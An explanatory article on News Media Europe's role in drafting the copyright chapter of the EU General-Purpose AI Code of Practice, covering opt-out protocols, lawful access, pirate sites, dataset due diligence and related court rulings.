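# News Media Europe and the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

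## News Media Europe, EU copyright law and the drafting of the code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The code's copyright chapter contains one commitment and five measures, which cover the provider's copyright policy, lawful access to the web pages its crawlers copy, opt-outs, infringing output, and complaints.

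Rightsholders (owners of copyright or related rights) spent most of a year trying to influence the code's copyright chapter. News Media Europe, a Brussels trade association for the news industry, was one of them. It took part in the drafting and then rejected the result.

### The association

News Media Europe started work on 1 January 2016, after publishers from 11 countries decided to leave an older body, the European Newspaper Publishers' Association. The founders came from Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Ireland, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Belgium (Flanders only), Spain, Estonia and Cyprus, and had more than 2,100 titles between them. News Media Europe's *Copyright recommendations for the next European Commission (2024-2029)*, a policy paper of April 2024, says the group represents over 2,700 news brands in print, online, radio and television, through national associations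 from sixteen countries. Its president since June 2026, the Finnish executive Juha Laakkonen, chairs the Finnish publishers' association, and its *Presidency* page lists vice-presidents from Norway, the Czech Republic, Spain and the United Kingdom. Despite the 2016 split, the two newspaper associations were on the same side over AI, and both signed every joint text on the code discussed here.

The association's Brussels office is small: LobbyFacts' *News Media Europe*, a data card built from the EU's lobbying register, lists three full-time lobbyists and lobbying costs of €300,000 to €399,999 for 2023. Two of the three spoke for the association on the code. Wout van Wijk, the executive director, was quoted in its July 2025 press release on training data, and Iacob Gammeltoft, senior EU affairs manager, was the contact for its March 2025 statement on the third draft. The third lobbyist, Aurore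 Raoux, was a contact for the April 2024 recommendations. That same month, the association had a video call about AI and copyright with a member of Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová's cabinet. LobbyFacts lists only meetings with commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, so it would not show any contact with the officials who ran the drafting.

### The law behind the chapter

Under EU copyright law, anyone who wants to copy a protected work needs prior permission unless an exception applies. The relevant exception here covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data. The 2019 Copyright Directive has two versions of it. Article 3 is for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. Article 4 is open to anyone, including commercial companies, if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not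 reserved the right to mine it. Breaking through a paywall does not count as lawful access.

Article 4(3) governs that reservation, usually known as the opt-out. The rightsholder must make it expressly and "in an appropriate manner", for instance by machine-readable means when the content is online. A newspaper that makes its articles freely available without reserving its rights has no claim under Article 4 against a company that mines them. One of the main disputes over the code was about which signals count as appropriate, especially the status of robots.txt, the file in which a website operator specifies which pages named crawlers may fetch.

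Article 15 of the directive also gives press publishers their own right, lasting two years after publication, to control the online use of their press publications by platforms, search engines and other online services. The right does not cover hyperlinks, private use, single words or very short extracts. Because it belongs directly to the publisher, a newspaper can rely on it without proving that each journalist signed over the copyright in each article. However, the mining exception in Article 4 expressly applies to this right too, so a publisher that wants to keep miners out must opt out under it as well.

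The AI Act left these rules unchanged and added regulatory duties. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting opt-outs made under Article 4(3), including through "state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market by then, as WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The copyright chapter implements only point (c). The AI Office prepared the template for point (d) in a separate, parallel process, so rightsholders had to argue about each document separately.

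### What a signature proves

A provider that signs the code has a recognised way of showing the AI Office that it meets Article 53(1)(c), but signing does not prove that it does. Wolters Kluwer's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* concludes that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance even with the AI Act.

Signing the code proves even less about compliance with copyright law. According to the recitals of the final chapter, adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights", and interpreting that law remains up to national courts and the EU's Court of Justice. Before copying anything in a member state, signatories must also check that their policy complies with that state's version of the directive, and they risk liability if they don't. If a signatory's crawler obeys every robots.txt file but copies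 an article whose publisher had opted out in some other way, the provider may have kept its promise under the code, at least on robots.txt, but the publisher can still sue. A court would then decide whether the opt-out was valid.

Formally, the code could not take anything away from publishers, but they still had reason to care about it. Wolters Kluwer expected the AI Office to use the code to assess providers' compliance, and a regulator satisfied with a modest standard has little reason to investigate further. Publishers could sue instead, but the association said in 2024 that they lacked the time, money and staff for long proceedings.

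### What the association wanted before the drafting began

The April 2024 recommendations predate the code's first meeting by five months. News Media Europe called the AI Act "a very good first step, yet insufficient" and asked the next Commission for a targeted reopening of the Copyright Directive. Four of its requests bear on AI training:

- Prior authorisation. AI companies would need rightsholders' permission to use protected content for training generative AI systems or as part of their output.
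- Opt-in for the press. The Commission would review Article 4(3) so that nobody could mine press publications unless the publisher had agreed. The association argued that nobody had designed the mining rules with generative AI in mind, that opt-out tools were developing slowly and lacked shared standards, and that the burden on publishers was unreasonable.
- Payment. AI companies would owe fair remuneration and would have to put offers forward within clear time limits, to prevent delaying tactics.
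- A presumption of use. The EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights would presume that copyrighted works had gone into AI models, leaving developers to prove that they had not infringed or that they held licences. According to the association, the Danish government had already endorsed this idea, which came from its expert group on big technology companies.

The paper also covered older disputes with the platforms. The association wanted payment under Article 15 kept separate from commercial deals such as Google News Showcase, and binding arbitration when negotiations failed. It cited Australia, where the threat of arbitration had led to 30 agreements in a year, and Denmark, where Meta and TikTok had refused to negotiate, so there was nothing to mediate.

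The association could not have won any of its four main requests through the code, however well the drafting had gone, because each needs a change in legislation and a code under the AI Act has to accept the Article 4 opt-out as it stands. A few of its smaller requests could be addressed in the code. It asked that publishers who opt out should not lose visibility on platforms in retaliation, and the first draft contained a measure on that point. It also wanted the AI Act's transparency rules to require disclosure, ideally at a granular level, of which datasets had gone into a model, since the presumption of use was meant to build on that information.

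### How the drafting worked

Article 56 of the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts and revised them after each round of comments. Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, chaired the copyright work, with Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor in Ottawa, as vice-chair.

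The opening plenary took place on 30 September 2024. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that nearly 1,000 participants attended, including many professional organisations. Participants split into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Providers, the code's main addressees, also had their own workshops, the first on 23 October.

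| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft; survey open until 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft; written comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 53 duties begin to apply |

The AI Office collected comments on the first draft through an online survey. Each organisation could submit one response, in which it rated every measure on a scale from removing it to "close to where it needs to be" and could explain its ratings in boxes of at most 2,000 characters. The survey did not cover the training-data summary. The AI Office promised to keep responses confidential, which limits what the public can know about them, but respondents could still publish their own. These details come from *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the form as completed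 by COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain.

The copyright measures got shorter with each round. In the introductory note to the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair and vice-chair wrote that they had kept the core elements of the first two drafts "in a simplified and clearer form". Officials involved in the drafting told Kroet, in the Euronews report *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says*, that the rules had to be abstract because they had to work for many sectors, from music to text. In March the Commission still expected a final version in May. The final version was published about ten weeks after the 2 May target, and providers had a little over three weeks to decide whether to sign before their duties took effect.

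### What the association published, and when

News Media Europe put its name to seven public texts on the code or the rules around it between October 2024 and July 2025.

- 29 October 2024: a joint letter to members of the European Parliament, the incoming commissioners and the member states, asking for a "meaningful implementation" of the AI Act. IMPALA's *Joint letter of creators and rightholders organisations* (2024) is one copy. The number of signatories is either 24 or 25, because the Federation of European Publishers' *Cultural Creators Industries call on meaningful implementation of the AI Act* mentions 23 organisations besides itself and News Media Europe mentions 24. The letter is older than the first draft and so cannot be a comment on it.
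- 27 January 2025: a letter about the second draft to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. The copy on the site of the European Magazine Media Association has 16 signatories, among them publishers of books, magazines and academic journals, film producers, record companies and picture agencies. The association posted a notice in its own words the same day, News Media Europe's *Rightsholders warn Commission about AI Code of Practice (CoP)* (2025).
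- 27 March 2025: News Media Europe's *Statement of concern regarding draft AI code of practice* (2025), on the third draft, which it issued alone. It has no formal addressee, but the association urged the Commission and the member states not to endorse the copyright chapter. The text describes the third draft as "published last week", so the association probably wrote it some days before the date it carries.
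- 28 March 2025: a joint statement on the third draft by 38 organisations, again without a named addressee. AEPO-ARTIS (2025), a body for performers' collecting societies, reproduced it in full. This coalition was much wider than the January one and included journalists, translators, actors, screenwriters and musicians.
- 5 April 2025: an open letter to readers from EFJ, EMMA, ENPA and News Media Europe (2025), that is, the European journalists' federation and three publishers' associations. They asked the new Commission to act on AI but did not mention the code, so the letter belongs to the wider campaign.
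- 24 July 2025: News Media Europe's *European Commission's AI transparency template facilitates theft by AI companies*, a press release calling on the Commission to revise the training-data template. The association issued this one alone as well.
- 30 July 2025: News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), on the final code, the Commission's guidelines and the template. It contains appeals to the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states. The version on the site of the record industry's federation, IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), has 40 signatories.

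The association's individual view of the copyright chapter is therefore known mainly from two short texts about drafts, the January notice and the March statement. Its only statement on the final chapter is the joint one, whose wording 40 organisations had to accept. This list may be incomplete. News Media Europe published further position papers on 13 May, 26 May and 18 July 2025, the last of them eight days after the code, but it is not clear whether any of the three concerns the code.

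The larger gap concerns the first draft, on which no comments under News Media Europe's name alone have come to light. It very likely did comment, because the 16 signatories of the January letter referred to their "constructive engagement" in the consultation on that draft, and in March News Media Europe described itself as a participant whose repeated feedback the drafters had ignored. Other participants were more open. The European Alliance of News Agencies, for example, published its remarks on the second draft in *Comments and suggestions on the second draft of the Code of Practice* (Krawarik, Majestr and colleagues, 2025). Without an equivalent from News Media Europe, nobody outside the process can check which of its suggestions the chairs received in November 2024, or whether they led to any change in the second draft.

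## Opt-outs and web crawlers

Robots.txt is a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. A compliant crawler fetches it before anything else and looks for the rules that apply to it. Each group of rules names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to cover every crawler without its own group, and then lists the parts of the site that should not be crawled. The file doesn't enforce these rules, so a crawler that ignores it can still fetch the pages unless the site blocks it in some other way.

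Website operators began using robots.txt in the 1990s to manage search engines and other crawlers, and it is poorly suited to copyright. A newspaper has to know the name of each crawler it wants to block, and new ones keep appearing. It can block all crawlers with an asterisk, but then it must write exceptions for the search engines it depends on. If a company uses the same crawler name for search and AI training, the newspaper cannot allow one use and refuse the other. The file also applies to a site, or to folders and pages within it, rather than to individual works. A photographer whose picture appears in the newspaper does not control the newspaper's file, and when the newspaper syndicates an article, the copy falls under the robots.txt of whichever site publishes it.

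The alternatives each fix part of this:

- **The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep).** W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* is a specification written for the Copyright Directive's opt-out. The publisher sets a value meaning "mining rights reserved" in a file on its server, in the header sent with each page or in the page's own code, and can link to its licensing conditions. The signal addresses anyone who mines, so the publisher needs no list of crawler names. It still belongs to the site or page, though, and a partner that republishes the text has to set it again.
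- **Metadata inside the file.** CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, wants the AI Office to recognise the IPTC fields that agencies embed in their images. These can travel with a copy. However, de Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology-industry blog, objects that websites routinely strip such data, that anyone can alter it, and that it cannot reliably show who owns the work. An article copied as plain text has nowhere to carry it at all.
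- **Written terms and conditions.** A publisher can reserve exactly what it likes in ordinary language, with no technical skill. The crawler's operator then has to find the right page and interpret it.

### From "best efforts" to a firm but narrow duty

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* condensed the second draft's five measures on crawling into two, one of which dealt with opt-outs. Under that measure, signatories would "employ web-crawlers that read and follow instructions" in robots.txt. They would only "make best efforts to identify and comply with" other machine-readable protocols, and only if these either came out of a cross-industry standard-setting process or were state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level.

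Measure 1.3 of the final code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, drops the words "best efforts". Signatories now commit "to identify and comply with" other qualifying protocols, just as they commit to follow robots.txt. This moves the text towards the obligation of result (a duty to achieve the outcome, not merely to try) that News Media Europe had demanded for the copyright chapter in March 2025. But the conditions for qualifying also became stricter. A protocol must either have been adopted by an international or European standardisation organisation or pass the test of wide adoption and general agreement, which now also requires it to be technically implementable. The commitment on robots.txt became narrower too. The third draft bound signatories to every later version, whereas the final code binds them only to versions that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which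 maintains the standard, has shown to be workable for AI companies and content providers.

The provisions on crawler information improved for publishers between the third draft and the final text. Under the third draft, signatories would take "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders find out about their crawlers, with publishing the details given only as an example. In the final text, they commit to publish which crawlers they use, how those crawlers treat robots.txt and what else they do about opt-outs. They also commit to offer automatic notice of changes, for instance through a web feed. Newspapers need this information because they cannot block a crawler by name unless they know about it.

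The final code protects publishers' visibility in search less than the third draft did. Both versions encourage but do not require signatories that run a search engine to protect publishers who opt out. The third draft asked them to ensure that opting out did not "negatively affect the findability" of the content. The final code covers only cases where complying with an opt-out would "directly lead to adverse effects on the indexing". A page can stay in the index but rank so low that hardly anyone finds it.

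### Whether written terms count

News Media Europe criticised the opt-out measure in the third draft for favouring robots.txt, which it called an "arbitrary privilege" given despite a collective call from rightsholders for flexibility. It also objected that the measure arbitrarily excluded means other than protocols, such as legal terms and conditions, which it said rightsholders use widely.

The wording of the directive supports the association on robots.txt, since Article 4(3) mentions no particular protocol. COMMUNIA, which favours broad reuse of works, also opposed relying on robots.txt. Still, "arbitrary" seems too strong. Crawler operators already knew how to read robots.txt, which made it an obvious starting point for a code that needed a minimum every signatory could meet. Measure 1.3 also leaves rightsholders free, as a matter of copyright law, to opt out in any other appropriate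 way, but it does not commit signatories to look for those other signals.

It is harder to tell whether legal terms count as a valid opt-out. The phrase "such as machine-readable means" in Article 4(3) of the directive suggests that machine-readable means are only one way to opt out. Recital 18 is stricter. It treats them as the only appropriate means for content that is publicly available online, but it counts a website's terms and conditions among them. It is therefore unclear whether terms in ordinary language are always machine-readable, or only when a machine can act on them.

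Courts have differed on what form an opt-out must take. In the best-known case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a dataset of images for AI training. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court favoured accepting reservations in natural language, against what Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* describes as the prevailing view. Late that year the Amsterdam District Court decided *DPG Media v. HowardsHome*. According to Open Future's *LAION Round 2*, it held that Article 4(3) prescribes no single technical standard but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court went further, accepting that a ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy could be enough. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case concerned AI training.

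The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. One ground, according to HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, was that LAION could rely on the separate exception for scientific research. The court also considered the opt-out. According to Freshfields, it found that a declaration is machine-readable if a machine can both perceive and interpret it, and that the declaration need not mention text and data mining if its meaning covers it. Kneschke's opt-out argument failed because he had not shown that machines could do this with natural language in 2021, when LAION downloaded the image. The court expressly allowed a further appeal, heise's *AI Training* reports, and HLC lists the case as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice.

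The appeal ruling went against written terms as they stood in 2021, but the same reasoning may not hold for much later cases. The first part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. A company whose product can summarise a contract will struggle to argue that no machine can understand a sentence forbidding data mining. The second part sets out LAION's reply that a machine must be able to locate, understand and correctly classify a restriction without risk of misreading it. This objection is serious at the scale of the web, where terms are often vague and sit on a different page from the article.

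The drafters chose a restrictive reading when the courts had not settled the question, and News Media Europe was right to object that its members' terms might be valid. It was less careful in June 2026, when it argued that the directive requires recognition of natural-language reservations. Article 4(3) does not mention them, and the Hamburg appeal court made their validity depend on what machines could do at the time.

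### One article on two websites

Suppose a newspaper blocks a signatory's crawler by name in robots.txt, sets TDMRep to "reserved" across its site, and forbids text and data mining in its terms. A partner site republishes one of the newspaper's articles, allows all crawlers in its own robots.txt, and does not reserve rights in any other way. The signatory would have the following duties under the opt-out measure.

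| What the crawler meets | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's robots.txt | Must obey | Must obey |
| The newspaper's TDMRep signal | Best efforts, if the protocol qualifies | Must obey, if the protocol qualifies |
| The newspaper's written terms | No duty | No duty |
| The copy on the partner site | No duty to stay away | No duty to stay away |

On the newspaper's own site, robots.txt is enough to exclude the signatory's existing crawler. The other signals matter only when the signatory launches a second crawler under a new name, which the old rule does not cover. The newspaper then depends on TDMRep, and until that protocol qualifies, neither version of the code requires the new crawler to stop. The final code's notification duty would at least let the newspaper update its robots.txt file, but the new crawler could have copied a good deal by then.

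The final code helps with the partner's copy only if the article carries embedded metadata in a qualifying format. The newspaper could still argue under copyright law that its reservation covers the article wherever it appears, because Article 4(3) refers to rightsholders reserving the use of *works*. None of the rulings above decides that point. A syndication contract that requires the partner to set the same reservations is safer.

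### The search for an agreed list

Much therefore depended on which protocols would qualify. The Commission opened a consultation on 1 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Launches Consultations on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions* gives the original deadline as 9 January 2026. CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols* reports that the Commission then extended it to 23 January. The Commission planned to hold workshops, reach general agreement and publish a list, to be reviewed at least every two years. Code signatories would have to respect the listed protocols, and the Commission would expect the same of other providers under the AI Act. The starting point was a study by the EU Intellectual Property Office. AEPO-ARTIS noted that seven technical solutions in the study looked capable of wide adoption.

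CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, an account of the consultation results, reports strong disagreement among rightsholders over the seven protocols. The Commission published its own summary in May 2026. News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright* (2026) singles out the summary's finding that rightsholders across sectors worried about non-compliance because, for most protocols, nobody can track whether a crawler has respected a reservation.

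At a Commission workshop on 2 June, AI providers maintained that the available protocols, including TDMRep, were not sufficiently developed. News Media Europe found this hard to reconcile with the duty to respect appropriate reservations. De Champris defends the providers' position, arguing that none of the seven solutions is fit for purpose and that TDMRep is unworkable and redundant, since it came from French publishers through a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), not from a formal standards body. De Champris also complains that the Commission shut technology trade associations out of the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) shows that the Commission had published a report on the meeting by 10 June. The Commission then delayed the second workshop.

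No agreed list of opt-out protocols existed by early September 2026, and there has been no sign of one since. Publishers therefore lose much of the benefit of removing "best efforts" from Measure 1.3, because the firm duty to obey other protocols doesn't cover TDMRep without that agreement.

Formal standardisation has not filled the gap either. An IETF working group has been trying to extend robots.txt with a shared vocabulary for AI uses. By December 2025 its draft defined two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and Wolters Kluwer reported that neither was close to consensus. Private schemes moved faster, but more formats do not help much if crawlers have no duty to read them. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, launched an extension of robots.txt with separate settings for AI training, AI input and search. A group backed mainly by US online publishers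 and content delivery networks released a protocol that can also include payment terms.

The European Commission said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), filed in July, that it was finalising a study on a registry of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content. In principle, such a registry could recognise the partner site's copy in the example above, which robots.txt and TDMRep cannot do.

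### Evidence that crawlers ignore opt-outs

By June 2026 News Media Europe was still defending written terms, but it now argued that the discussion put too much emphasis on the technical form of opt-outs when publishers could not see whether anyone respected them. It wrote that publishers typically use robots.txt and TDMRep, while crawlers ignore both, change their settings and grow in number. It wanted providers to carry the burden of proof, and AI agents to identify themselves and respect opt-outs.

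News Media Europe cited a 2024 Utrecht University study that found press content in ChatGPT's training data, and said researchers had replicated it in Belgium, Denmark, Sweden, Poland, Ireland and Finland. This evidence supports the claim that models were trained on newspapers, but it does not by itself show that a crawler ignored an opt-out. The articles could have come from a licensed source, a copy on another site, or a crawl made before the publisher reserved its rights. The association also cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case about books, which is even weaker evidence of how crawlers treat news sites.

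According to News Media Europe, a study by NDP Nieuwsmedia, the Dutch trade organisation for private press publishers, found that robots.txt opt-outs "were not respected at all". If that is right, it is a bigger problem for publishers than the choice of protocols, since robots.txt is the one signal that every signatory has promised to follow. But News Media Europe gives no sample size, dates or crawler names, so readers cannot tell whether the crawlers' operators had signed the code or whether it was in force at the time. NDP Nieuwsmedia also has a stake in the result. The finding gives the AI Office a reason to check signatories' crawlers, but it does not yet prove that they broke Measure 1.3.

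### The *Like Company* opinion

*Like Company v Google* is the Court of Justice's first generative AI case. Like Company runs Hungarian news portals and relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive. It alleges that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced the articles in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

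The Advocate General advised the Court not to answer the questions on training. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) explains that he saw no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles, and that he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication, which is what Article 15 covers. He still gave his view that training involves copying protected works, but that the mining exception generally permits it. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) adds that this permission holds unless publishers opt out.

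If the judges agree with the Advocate General, the opt-out rule will cover AI training as it does other text and data mining, despite News Media Europe's argument that it was not designed for generative AI. That would make the dispute over what counts as a valid opt-out more important, but would not obviously resolve it. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) has headings in its table of contents on the scope of the exception and its effect on rightsholders, but none on the form of a reservation. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

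Publishers did better on live answers, where a chatbot fetches an article and reuses it. Szpunar thinks there may be an infringement if the chatbot gets round effective technical barriers, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The facts in an article remain free to reuse. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to all have implicitly consented to this use.

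In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) points to Szpunar's remark that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them through robots.txt may affect how a site appears in search results. Yet a few points later, Szpunar concludes that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news. Schrepel finds this unconvincing because a publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while Google can turn to the next publisher. The criticism seems right for a company that also runs a dominant search engine, but much less so for an AI developer without one. It also points to a weakness in Measure 1.3's provision on search, which only encourages signatories to avoid such harm, and only in connection with mining and training.

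The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges began deliberating after he delivered it, and they had not ruled by early December 2026.

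## Lawful access, outside datasets, infringing output and complaints

The rest of the copyright chapter covers how signatories access the works they copy, what they check before using someone else's dataset, what their models reproduce, and how they handle complaints. News Media Europe's main objection to the drafts of these measures was that they committed signatories only to making an effort.

### Efforts and outcomes

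An obligation of means requires a company to make a reasonable effort, while an obligation of result requires it to achieve the outcome. Suppose a software fault leads a signatory's crawler to copy subscriber-only articles. The signatory has breached an obligation of result, but it has not breached an obligation of means if it tested the crawler properly and fixed the fault quickly.

In January 2025 News Media Europe objected that phrases such as "reasonable steps", "proportionate" and "best efforts" diluted existing duties. It wanted the code to set out clear principles, such as observing lawful access, and let the courts interpret softer standards. In March it added that "a large body of case law" supported obligations of result, but did not name any cases.

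This argument is partly right, because neither condition of the mining exception, lawful access and the absence of an opt-out, depends on effort. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* that a signatory training in the EU could make its "best efforts" on opt-outs and still fall outside the exception. But Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a *policy* for complying with copyright law, and no policy produces the right outcome every time. The drafters could reasonably describe the steps a provider should take, as long as nobody mistook those steps for the copyright rule.

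Some participants thought the same wording was too strict. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says a company can arguably satisfy the lawful-access condition just by not using illegal means, so promising efforts to "ensure" lawful access would add a duty to check. But COMMUNIA agreed with News Media Europe that the code should not interpret copyright law, and argued that only the Court of Justice can define lawful access.

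The case for proportionality starts from recital 109 of the AI Act, under which compliance should "take due account of the size of the provider" and small firms should have simpler ways to comply. The European AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, therefore excused small and medium-sized companies from much of the record-keeping and from accepting formal complaints. The case is also practical, because no crawler can establish who licensed every page it visits.

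However, the same recital does not change copyright law. In their joint letter of January 2025, News Media Europe and its co-signatories accepted that a company's size could affect how it meets its duties, but not whether it has them. The third draft dropped the specific exemptions for small firms. The final code adjusts for size only in commitments "that require proportionate measures", and only the one on infringing output contains the word "proportionate".

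| Duty | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access when crawling | Reasonable and proportionate efforts | Firm duty not to bypass paywalls | Firm duty not to bypass paywalls |
| Avoiding pirate sites | Reasonable and proportionate measures | Reasonable efforts, recognised sites only | Firm duty, recognised sites only |
| Checking outside datasets | Reasonable and proportionate efforts | Reasonable efforts, robots.txt only | None |
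| Preventing infringing output | Best efforts | Reasonable efforts | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards |
| Acting on complaints | Internal process, small firms exempt | No express duty | Diligently and within a reasonable time |

### Paywalls and pirate sites

The second draft's duty on lawful access covered everything a signatory mined for training, including material crawled by others. A separate measure dealt with "widely known" pirate sites, meaning those that offer infringing content on a commercial scale and have no substantial legitimate uses. The first draft had instead referred signatories to the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) objected that this list collects stakeholders' reports and contains no findings of illegality, and the drafters removed the reference.

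The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced the general duty with two narrower ones, both limited to crawling. Signatories would not circumvent paywalls or other effective technical barriers to access. They would make reasonable efforts to exclude pirate domains, but only those that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area had recognised as such. The duty on paywalls had become firm, but signatories no longer had to use their own judgement about a notorious site that no authority had dealt with.

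News Media Europe's list of problems with the third draft began with the absence of a "general principle of lawful access and authorisation". STM's *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act’s GPAI*, a copy of the coalition's text of 28 March, argued that a provider could not establish lawful access just by respecting technical barriers and avoiding a "narrow and incomplete set of piracy sites". The Swedish Rights Alliance, in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025), warned that AI companies could essentially gain access to all books, films and music because there are so many pirate services and court proceedings take so long. The warning describes the gap in the draft well enough, but copyright law would still have applied to the copying.

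The final code strengthened both duties. Signatories commit not to circumvent technological measures against "unauthorised acts", whereas the third draft mentioned only access. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says this commitment extends to measures that prevent copying on pages anyone may read. It also says signatories should not circumvent website terms, which is hard to reconcile with wording that covers only technological measures.

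The final code replaces "reasonable efforts" to exclude pirate sites with a plain commitment to exclude them, and it drops the condition that a site have no substantial legitimate uses. But it now covers only sites that a court or public authority has recognised as infringing "persistently and repeatedly" on a commercial scale. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* criticises the commercial-scale limit for implying that non-commercial piracy is acceptable. An EU website is supposed to link to the relevant authorities' lists of these sites.

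The association also got some of the principle it wanted, though only in the recitals, where signatories acknowledge the rules on prior consent and lawful access. The second draft had a similar passage about authorisation, but the third draft left it out. The final text also describes the two duties as steps to "help ensure" lawful access, where the third draft had "ensure". That makes it harder for a signatory to argue that following both duties proves it had lawful access.

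### A paywalled article on an unlisted site

Suppose a newspaper publishes a subscriber-only investigation and opts out through robots.txt and TDMRep. Another site gets the text through a subscriber's account and republishes it without a paywall or an opt-out. No court or authority has acted against that site when a signatory's crawler copies the article from it the next day.

The second draft would have given the newspaper some basis for objecting, because it required the signatory to make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access, and to avoid the site altogether if it was a widely known pirate site. Under the third draft and the final code, the signatory has kept its commitments. Its crawler bypassed no paywall, because the other site had already done that, and it found no opt-out on the page. The signatory also did not have to exclude the site.

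A court ruling against the site could change that for later crawls. But Measure 1.2 depends on the site's status "at the time of web-crawling", so it does not require the signatory to remove what it has already collected. The operator can also move the articles to a new domain, which forces the newspaper to start again.

News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on a targeted initiative* (2026) calls such sites one of the relevant ways journalism leaks to AI developers. The association argues that a register will not work because new sites will replace those on it. It wants providers to disclose where their training data came from and the Commission to act against the sites.

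News Media Europe gives no figures for how many articles reach AI developers this way, and it does not name the sites or models. The route is plausible, and the final code leaves it open. A register could still help against large, long-established pirate libraries, which take time to rebuild, but it is a much weaker defence against small sites that copy current news and can quickly reappear under another name.

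The newspaper can still sue the AI company, but the outcome may depend on what "lawful access" means. On COMMUNIA's reading, opening a public page without illegal means might be enough. Rightsholders maintain that respecting technical barriers is not enough. The Court of Justice would have to settle the point.

### Datasets obtained from others

AI companies also train on datasets compiled by others, such as the LAION image dataset in the Kneschke case. The first draft called for reasonable copyright due diligence before a signatory contracted for such a dataset. Under the second draft, signatories would seek assurances about a private dataset's copyright status, lawful access and compliance with the limits of the mining exceptions, and would examine whether those assurances were plausible. Where assurances were insufficient, particularly for public datasets, signatories would study the dataset's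 description and analyse random samples. They would not have to check every work.

News Media Europe and its co-signatories were not satisfied with this. In their January letter, they warned that providers could escape copyright liability by relying on "flimsy warranties" from dataset compilers, some of them in countries where EU rules would be hard to enforce. Since the code does not affect liability, the likelier risk was that the AI Office would accept such warranties as sufficient.

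The third draft reduced all this to a commitment to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected the material had obeyed robots.txt, for instance by checking the supplier's website or asking the supplier. The measure did not require signatories to reject the dataset if the crawler had not obeyed it. It also left out pirated material, other forms of opt-out and the limits of the research exception.

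News Media Europe complained that the draft lacked "meaningful due diligence" and did not require providers to engage in "any fact finding exercise". The criticism about due diligence was fair, but the draft did require limited fact-finding, because providers had to ask about robots.txt.

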